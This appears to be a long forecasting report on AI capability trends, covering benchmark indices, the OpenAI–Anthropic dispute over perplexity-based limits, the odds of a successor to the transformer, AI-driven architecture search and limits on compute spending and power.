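Pretraining has started to improve again, so the earlier lull was temporary, as some had argued. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's perplexity curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then falls steeply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to help from AI.

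### How fast capability has grown

To follow progress across these changes, a forecaster needs a measure that does not depend on the training method. According to Sarma and colleagues, ordinary benchmarks saturate too soon, the leading ones often within two years of release.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which

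expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

Here a is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the method can put old and new benchmarks on one scale without every model taking every test. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

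Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5 scored about 138 two years later. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison, because it made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model behind V3. V3 scored 133 in December 2024, and R1 scored 140 less than four weeks later. This gain equals more than a year's progress at the older rate and involved no new pretraining.

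A separate analysis by Epoch AI finds that the wider speed-up, a 90% increase in the rate of progress on the index, began in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Either the method cannot date the change precisely, or something besides reasoning contributed.

METR's time horizon expresses AI ability as a task length, which is easier to interpret. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve showing how the models' chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

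*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The slowdown expected from the arithmetic of reinforcement learning has not yet appeared.

If the new rate holds, AI will complete month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) with a 50% success rate by around September 2027. At the old rate, it would do so by about the middle of 2028. Both dates are earlier than 2029, the date Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model gave with no slowdown in compute growth.

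### What a continuing trend shows

This record can be read as reassuring for forecasters. Laboratories put compute into whichever method currently adds the most capability, so the overall trend can continue even as returns from individual methods decline. Someone who in 2024 expected progress to stall because pretraining had stalled would have been wrong within a year.

The record is also short and includes one large change of method. That change arrived when developers needed it, but the next may not. The trend also became much steeper, so someone extending the index in early 2024 would have predicted the right direction but been wrong about the rate by more than half. Over fifteen years, an error of that size matters more than whether the gains come from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

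It is also becoming less clear that compute drives the trend. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

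Anthropic has also disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, far less than outsiders had estimated, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). This affects how forecasters divide past progress between compute and better software. Epoch AI separates the two by comparing index scores with estimates of training compute. If the compute estimate for a model is five times too high, the estimate of its software efficiency is five times too low.

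Compute may still matter indirectly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling of speed from AI labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back. But he leaves open the possibility that many better algorithms emerge only at larger training scales, in which case progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, described in the first section, is consistent with this. METR foresaw no such bottleneck at Anthropic.

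### The case for a plateau

Human text is finite. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If model size and data scale equally, data grows with the square root of compute, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP about 180 trillion. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the useful stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need all 300 trillion. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP and growing 5× a year, training runs would reach that size in three and a half years.

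Developers can continue past that point with synthetic data, which is text written by models, or with data from models acting in simulations and the real world. Genewein and colleagues think such data may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly. Reinforcement learning already works this way, since the model learns from its own attempts. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, and much harder where success takes months to show or only an expert can judge it. Cotra was most uncertain about how much data it takes to tell whether a small change made a model better, and this has become a practical problem for training on long tasks.

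A second argument is that the newer methods need a lot of compute for each gain. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in 2025 from OpenAI's charts that ten times more reinforcement-learning compute gives about the same gain as three times more reasoning time. At that ratio, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in reasoning time would take ten thousand times more reinforcement-learning compute. This is a strong reason not to expect scale alone to repeat the gains of 2025.

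Extra reasoning costs money each time someone uses the model, but its price is falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, reasoning that costs a hundred times too much today would become affordable in two to three years. The gains in time horizon during 2026 also suggest that developers have found better methods since the charts from 2024 were made.

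Weak transfer is the more serious problem for a long-term forecast, because "most desk work" includes many tasks that nobody has trained a model to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored within about three points of the leader at the time on the capabilities index, but Signal to Noise points out that it solved only about 12% of the puzzles on a chess benchmark from Epoch AI, and suggests that skills appear mainly where developers aim their later training.

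Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than forecasts extending METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes part of the gap to evaluators' preference for tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

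Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, and an 80% threshold gives shorter task lengths than METR's usual 50%. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Still, Naam's evidence is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job. Some researchers conclude that closing the remaining gaps requires a new architecture, a view the next section discusses.

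### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the two leading American laboratories argued publicly over whether the loss that scaling laws predict still measures progress. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a series of perplexity limits and cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

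Pachocki argues that perplexity has remained useful for years while benchmarks saturated, and that this holds whether people or AI do the research. He also lists its weaknesses, including that laboratories test on different data, that a perplexity value doesn't correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows the lowest possible value. The most important weakness here is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower perplexity at all.

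Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Faisal reports the comparison at the centre of his argument, which sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index:

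| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss can be used to roughly estimate the minimum of a model's ability but not the maximum. He warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

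If a forecaster in March 2023 had known exactly how the loss of OpenAI's models would change, they would have predicted almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 to 153 over that period. Loss was a good guide to ability while pretraining supplied most of the gains, but not after laboratories found another source of gains.

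Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much progress the measure misses. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear formula:

index score = constant + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total. An estimated 6.9 points of that, or about half, would have continued with perplexity held fixed (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

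As OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's version of the index rose 22 points in 11 months, more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate, while loss stayed nearly constant. This fits the idea that the first large investments in reinforcement learning brought an unusually quick gain, but a few models from one company can't establish it.

Some objections concern the measurement. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers said that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was partly due to testing on code, which recent models see more of in training, but Ivanov's results on the open models hardly changed when he used web text instead. A company could also game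 the score. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

Kaplan would combine an index of ability after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. An index is also the better choice for forecasting, since it counts gains from any stage of training. Its weakness, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, is that people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. The speed-up of 2024 appears in both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons, but the two may agree because they share a distortion.

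## When a new architecture might replace the transformer

Researchers disagree about whether the transformer can take AI to human-level ability, and those who doubt it disagree about how much would have to change. The size of the change matters for a long forecast because larger changes have been rarer and leave fewer of the old measurements usable.

### How much would have to change

The most conservative position is that a large transformer with additions will be enough. Its supporters can point to the past three years, when laboratories kept the core design and found new gains elsewhere as those from pretraining weakened. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that a model whose parameters stay frozen after training will not reach human-level general intelligence (AGI). They think a model needs better memory, continued learning and better decisions in situations that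 respond to its actions. They expect these improvements to evolve from the present paradigm, because many researchers with access to the largest models are already working on them.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks deep learning is the right foundation but language models are the wrong thing to build on it. The article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the publication Transformer, describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). While a language model predicts the next word, a JEPA model compresses what it sees into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, so it can ignore details that don't matter. LeCun would pair this with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. The aim is a world model, an internal simulation that lets an AI work out what an action will do before taking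 it. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 has followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, would change how models are trained instead. His program AlphaZero became superhuman at several board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to produce general intelligence the same way. It has raised more than $1 billion, as has LeCun's AMI Labs.

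Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the human cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm throughout, which must be fairly simple because the genome that encodes it is small. People invented farming, science and computers with that same design, unmodified. Byrnes expects language models to stall near the limits of what people already know, because they get most of their power from imitating human text. He suspects that an AI with the brain's algorithm could be trained and run on a gaming computer.

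Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks on their own are unreliable with abstract rules, and that general intelligence will have to combine them with explicit symbols and logic of the kind older AI programs used. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, argues that a trained language model can recombine what it has stored but cannot form new concepts, because its architecture and weights are fixed.

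The evidence is strongest against Cao's version. Genewein and colleagues list several new mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. It is hard to call this recombination without saying the same of most human mathematics. The proof is weaker evidence against LeCun, because current training methods work best on tasks that a computer can check, and mathematics is one of them.

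LeCun's strongest evidence is how much experience machines need. The news site Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires of learner drivers with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's driving system has covered. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the learner has spent about sixteen years seeing and moving. Experiments on whether text predictors form world models have given mixed results. A small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board. Another learned to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map was full of impossible routes.

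These positions don't all require replacing the transformer. V-JEPA 2 processes video with transformer layers, so LeCun's proposal mainly changes what the network learns to predict. That would be a paradigm shift in the learning method that keeps much of the architecture. Silver's proposal could also use transformers.

### What researchers expect

Survey respondents tend to side with the sceptics. A March 2025 presidential panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. But the question did not distinguish between adding components to the transformer and replacing it, so someone who expected a language model with better memory to be enough for AGI could have answered with the majority. The respondents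 had also seen little of the progress that reinforcement learning brought later in 2025.

Large surveys that ask researchers for dates are even less help in judging whether the transformer will last, because the answers depend so much on the year and the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that in the latest survey, the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047. A survey one year earlier had given a date of 2060. Asked about the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, researchers gave a median of 2116.

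The leading laboratories are hedging on whether current architectures will be enough. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures.

### Estimating the wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and estimates how long one would take to arrive. He uses a short calculation based on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a long time yet.

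Suppose an approach will lead its field for T years in total, and a forecaster looks at it at a random moment in that period. It has already lasted t₀ years. The fraction of its life that has passed, t₀/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within the next t years if T is at most t₀ + t, which means that t₀/T is at least t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of this is 1 − t₀/(t₀ + t), or

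P(successor within t years) = t / (t₀ + t)

The chance reaches one half at t = t₀ and one quarter at t = t₀/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for a successor is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of sixteen years for a breakthrough of that size and a 25% chance of one within about five. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough as big as deep learning should allow a 25% chance of that breakthrough by the early 2030s, which is about when believers in scaling expect AGI.

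The same formula gives a 10% chance that the transformer's successor will take more than 81 years to arrive, which is just as important for a forecast.

### Testing the estimate

The calculation needs a starting date, and there are several reasonable ones. The table applies the formula to six of them.

| What the clock measures | Start | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
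| Transformers as the basis of leading language models (GPT-3) | 2020 | 2 years | 6 years | 70% |
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 61% |
| Attention, first added to recurrent translation models | 2014 | 4 years | 12 years | 54% |
| Deep learning since AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 years | 14 years | 50% |
| Modern deep learning, Alexander's date | 2010 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 47% |
| Multilayer neural networks | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 19% |

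The starting date makes little difference for the transformer, since any of the top three rows gives better than even odds of a successor by 2040. It matters much more for larger changes, because it is unclear whether "as big as deep learning" means as big as the advances of 2010 or as big as the multilayer network itself.

The choice of reference class also matters. The formula can be derived another way, by assuming that breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the forecaster knows of only one, t₀ years ago. A forecaster who knows of n breakthroughs, the earliest of them S years ago, can use

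P(no successor within t years) = (S / (S + t))ⁿ

Counting both the LSTM (1997) and the transformer (2017) gives a 25% chance of a new architecture within about four and a half years and a 50% chance within twelve, slightly later than Alexander's figures. His estimate for the deeper change depends on leaving out the 43-year gap between two landmarks on his own list, the multilayer network (1967) and deep learning (2010). Counting both of them gives a 25% chance of that change within about nine years, a 35% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance within 24 years.

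The same list includes smaller steps, such as training chatbots on human feedback (2022) and chain-of-thought reasoning (2024). If every landmark since 2010 counts, the median wait for another is only three years. So a forecaster should expect several more evolutions before 2040. The odds that the transformer will be replaced at least once by then are slightly better than even, and the odds that deep learning will be replaced are somewhat worse than even.

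All of these calculations treat breakthroughs as equally likely in any year, but good ideas may get harder to find. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between advances about constant. He thinks the unusually fast growth in AI researchers, and soon in AI systems that do research, will make the wait for the next breakthrough shorter than Lindy's law suggests. This argument is reasonable for the field as a whole but weaker for replacements of the transformer, because most of the new researchers work on improving transformers.

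A new architecture would also take time to be widely adopted. The transformer appeared in 2017, and the first hugely successful product built on it, ChatGPT, came five years later. Alexander argues that the next gap will be shorter because most of those five years were spent scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist. If someone invents a better approach in 2030, any large laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train it at the scale of the human brain.

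This works for an approach that lacks only compute, but world models also lack data. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose versions to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Language models advanced from there by training on the huge amount of text that already existed. World models need something like first-person video of ordinary tasks, and startups are paying people to wear head-mounted cameras while doing laundry.

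New designs may also need new training recipes and may be unable to reuse old models. The developers of Solar Open 2, a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, changed much of the previous version's attention system. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), only about 2.3% of the new model's parameters could start from the old model's values.

### Whether the old trend would continue

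Alexander also argues that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while transformers still turn extra compute into better results. If that stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing proposals until one works. Progress would then resume where it stopped and continue at the same rate. On this view, extrapolating from today's language models is the best way to forecast AI even if language models fail.

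Recent history partly supports the idea that a new method will emerge when the current one stalls. The efficiency trend continued unbroken through the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, and reinforcement learning was already available when the returns from pretraining fell. The idea is also plausible because a laboratory with billions of dollars of idle chips would have a strong incentive to try many alternatives.

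The claim that the rate would stay the same is harder to defend. Reasoning models more than doubled yearly progress on Epoch AI's index, even though they were only an evolution of existing models. The trend lines also start around 2010, so they cover a period in which a new method always turned up in time. Between 1967 and 2010, there were long periods when nobody had a replacement ready for existing neural network methods. Laboratories now have far more money and many more proposals, so another gap of decades seems unlikely, but a gap of several years would be enough to make a forecast for 2035 wrong.

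Progress could also jump above the previous trend. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a paradigm shift might bring large gains in data or energy efficiency, or overcome mathematical limits on what transformers can compute efficiently. If Byrnes is right about how little hardware a brain-like AI needs, the first laboratory to find the algorithm would already own far more than enough of it, and its system could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little warning.

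Genewein and colleagues agree with Alexander that a shift will probably come when the current paradigm reaches its ceiling. But they think a forecaster can say almost nothing about what lies beyond it, and they recommend more research on theories of intelligence that don't assume any particular architecture. The two positions are closer than they look, because Lindy's law gives a rough chance that a shift happens by some date but doesn't indicate how capable the new systems would be or how fast they would improve. Alexander fills that gap by assuming continuity, which has held for about fifteen years.

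### A wager on the transformer

In 2022, Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, made a bet that tests part of this. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" will still be the state of the art "in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on the bet, reproduces the terms quoted here.

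Rush gave his reasons that October in an interview on the CS224U podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022). He was interested in S4, a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. He had also been preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that nothing important in the core design was different. He wanted to believe that someone in a small university lab could still come up with something radically different.

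He already expected to lose the bet. Training a very large model means committing to a design, a budget and a set of engineering tools years in advance, so he thought companies would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. He also admitted that in 2017, as a translation researcher, he could not have foreseen how important the transformer would become. Any forecast of the next architecture has the same problem, because the successor may already exist in a paper that few people have noticed.

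At the time of the interview the transformer was a little over five years old and the deadline a little over four years away, so Lindy's law gave a successor about a 44% chance of arriving in time. In July 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus had posted a similar question about language modelling in December 2025, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020). Lindy's law gave about a 63% chance of a successor by then, but shortly before the question closed, its 65 forecasters put a 90% chance on transformer-derived models still leading. Lindy's law may overestimate the chance of change, but the two questions overlap so much that they are closer to one test than two. The formula also estimates when a successor will be invented, while both questions are about whether one has taken over.

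Forecasts on the wager have moved in Frankle's favour. On Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), the estimated chance that the proposition would come true rose from 72% in October 2024 to 98% by November 2025, though only 19 people had forecast. Manifold's traders were much less sure, at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Uncertainty about what "Transformer-like" means probably explains some of the gap. One trader asked whether hybrids count. Another reported that Rush had ruled that a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, counts as a transformer if the sub-networks are transformers.

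Hybrid models have since made the definition much more important. Standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A recurrent layer updates a fixed-size summary with each token, which takes much less computation for long texts but loses detail. Hybrids use both kinds of layer. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 among recent examples. Solar Open 2 has three low-computation layers for every standard one, and handles texts of a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation of a design that uses only standard layers.

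The research institute Ai2 tested the idea by building Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model nearly identical to its Olmo 3 transformer except for the architecture. The best mixture, with three recurrent layers to each attention layer, was about twice as efficient in pretraining as the transformer. Hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers beat the plain transformer, but hybrids with Mamba layers did worse than it, and the gaps persisted as the models grew. The hybrid's advantage shrank after later training, when it gained on knowledge tests and lost on long reasoning. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) says of hybrids in general only that they can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks.

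Whether such a model is "Transformer-like" depends on terminology. Some researchers call the layers that need less compute recurrent, and others call the same calculation linear attention. The Manifold market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which stood at 44%, counts linear attention as attention, so Solar Open 2 would qualify as a transformer. If only the original 2017 form counted as attention, three-quarters of the model's attention layers would not qualify.

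With less than four weeks to go, Frankle looks very likely to win under a generous reading, since every leading candidate still contains attention. Under a strict reading, outsiders might not be able to settle the bet, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their architectures. Interconnects estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the three had a frontier model with recurrent layers, but called this a total guess. If one did, part of the transformer may already have been replaced without a visible break in the trend lines.

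### The hardware lottery

If Rush loses, that would not prove that the transformer is the best design. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the important ideas by the end of the 1980s, but had to wait until the 2000s for graphics chips, designed for video games, that could train large networks quickly.

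The transformer suits those chips very well. Unlike an LSTM, it can process all the positions in a training text at once, and most of its work is large matrix multiplications. Rush described how this advantage could reinforce itself. Because transformers work, chipmakers build features for them, which makes transformers faster and harder for other architectures to compete with. He thought this was bad for the field in the long run, though possibly the quickest way to larger models in the short run.

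Olmo Hybrid shows the same effect in software. A hybrid should need less memory on long texts, which ought to greatly reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning. But the open-source programs for running models had far less mature code for the recurrent layers, and Ai2 had to turn off two standard optimisations to get accurate results. The model then ran so slowly that reinforcement learning took more compute than for the older transformer. According to an estimate in Interconnects, the tools needed another three to six months of work. That delay would hardly affect a forecast for 2040, but a design that needed a new kind of chip would be delayed by years, because engineers would have to develop and manufacture the chip before anyone could show that the design worked at scale.

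The lottery therefore affects forecasts in two opposite ways. It can delay a better design, keeping the transformer in use longer than its merits justify. It can also leave companies with the wrong hardware if a design that needs very different calculations wins anyway. Spiking networks on brain-like chips, a possibility Genewein and colleagues mention, would make much of today's investment in graphics chips less useful. An algorithm as efficient as the one Byrnes imagines would run on existing chips but need so few that chip prices might collapse.

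The lottery also partly supports Alexander's claim that a successor would inherit the industry's compute. Laboratories test new ideas on the chips they own, so an idea that runs badly on those chips is unlikely to become the successor. Existing chips are therefore less likely to be stranded over the next several years, and the next architecture is more likely to resemble the transformer.

### AI systems that search for architectures

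AI systems have started to search for a successor too, so the number of people looking for one may soon matter less. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes a design, writes the code, trains a small model and analyses the result before trying again. They gave it notes from about 100 papers and asked it to improve on DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers. It ran 1,773 rounds and produced 1,350 candidates, of which 105 beat DeltaNet. The best beat it by 0.97 points on average, nearly three times the gain from recent human improvements.

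Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used a team of 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a background in a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes but shared results. A scheduler gave more turns to agents whose ideas had worked recently, but reserved some for agents with less of a track record. Over 80 rounds, the agents trained and evaluated 63 designs with about 150 million parameters each.

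The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, has two memories. One gives every query the same general context, and the other gives an answer that depends on the query. When a prediction is wrong, the model corrects the general memory first, then uses the other to fix the remaining error. Four agents worked on the design in turn. One reversed the order of the two corrections after another agent's version improved text prediction but made retrieval worse.

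At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design beat its human-designed baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, by modest margins in every category of test. On synthetic retrieval tasks, its lead shrank from four points at the smaller size to less than half a point at the larger. Assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token, the larger model took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. The biggest current runs use at least several hundred thousand times more. Liu and colleagues compared the design only with other linear-attention designs, so the experiment does not show whether it would beat a standard transformer.

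The team's structure seems to have helped. Without the different backgrounds, the best score on the researchers' combined measure fell from 1.04 to 0.54, and the search stopped improving after round 22, while the full version found its best design in round 68. Each arrangement ran only once, so luck could explain some of the difference. The goal also mattered. When the agents aimed only to improve text prediction, they found a design that was much better on one prediction test but worse at common-sense reasoning and retrieval.

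In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent run about 100 experiments over ten weeks on an unusual kind of vision transformer. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on a small image benchmark. Dozens of later experiments brought almost no improvement until the researchers gave the agent access to scientific papers and changed several of its instructions. The final design was usable but below the state of the art on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark.

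Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of the plateau on their own rules. The agent kept a change only if it immediately beat the best design so far, which favored small, safe steps and discarded ideas that need several changes before they improve the results. The agent also became more cautious after bold ideas failed. When the researchers later told it to be bolder and suggested five example directions, its next experiments included versions of all five. Better instructions might produce more originality, but much of the originality here came from the researchers.

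All three projects improved an existing human design, so they are evidence for faster incremental improvement. The same process could still produce a larger change. The transformer itself recombined existing ideas, since its inventors kept the attention mechanism from earlier translation models and dropped the recurrent network around it. An AI system that tried thousands of combinations at a useful scale might find something comparable.

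The searches are also limited by the hardware lottery. Xu and colleagues required designs to train efficiently in parallel on current chips. Liu and colleagues rejected any candidate that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, so they would have rejected a design that needed a different kind of chip before training it.

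## How long spending, power and chip supply can keep growing

Any successor to the transformer would have to train on the computers companies have built by then, and how many they build depends mostly on money. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Budgets have grown 3.5× a year, which accounts for more than three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and better chips account for the rest. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, also mostly because developers spent more.

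Spending cannot keep growing 3.5× a year for another decade, as the first section showed. Developers have also relied on longer training runs and a rising share of the world's chips for growth, and both of these will run out before spending reaches the limit of what the economy can fund.

### Longer runs and larger shares

Training runs for frontier language models get about 1.4× longer each year, according to Epoch AI, which attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. This growth has a limit, because a very long run ends up using old chips and methods. A company that wants the best possible model by a fixed date can use better technology if it starts later, but it then has less time to train. When chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and price-performance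 1.35×, or 4.05× together, which makes g about 1.4 per year and the best length 8.6 months.

On the current trend, training runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If a developer kept adding chips at the same rate after that, its training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×.

The leading laboratories have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about 4× a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and social media recommendation systems.

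If two companies with a combined 20% of the world's computing power kept growing 4× a year while the world total grew 3×, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. To keep growing 4× a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world economy produces today.

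Progress would continue after spending stopped growing, because companies with a flat budget would still add chips every year, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

### The build-out in late 2026

The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The leading laboratories are still growing faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

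The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) and has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the next doubling will take about eleven months.

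The electric power of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the biggest sites now approach one gigawatt. At that pace, a single site would draw about 64 gigawatts in five years. All AI computing worldwide currently draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. Well before 2031, companies will have to spread training over many sites or accept slower growth.

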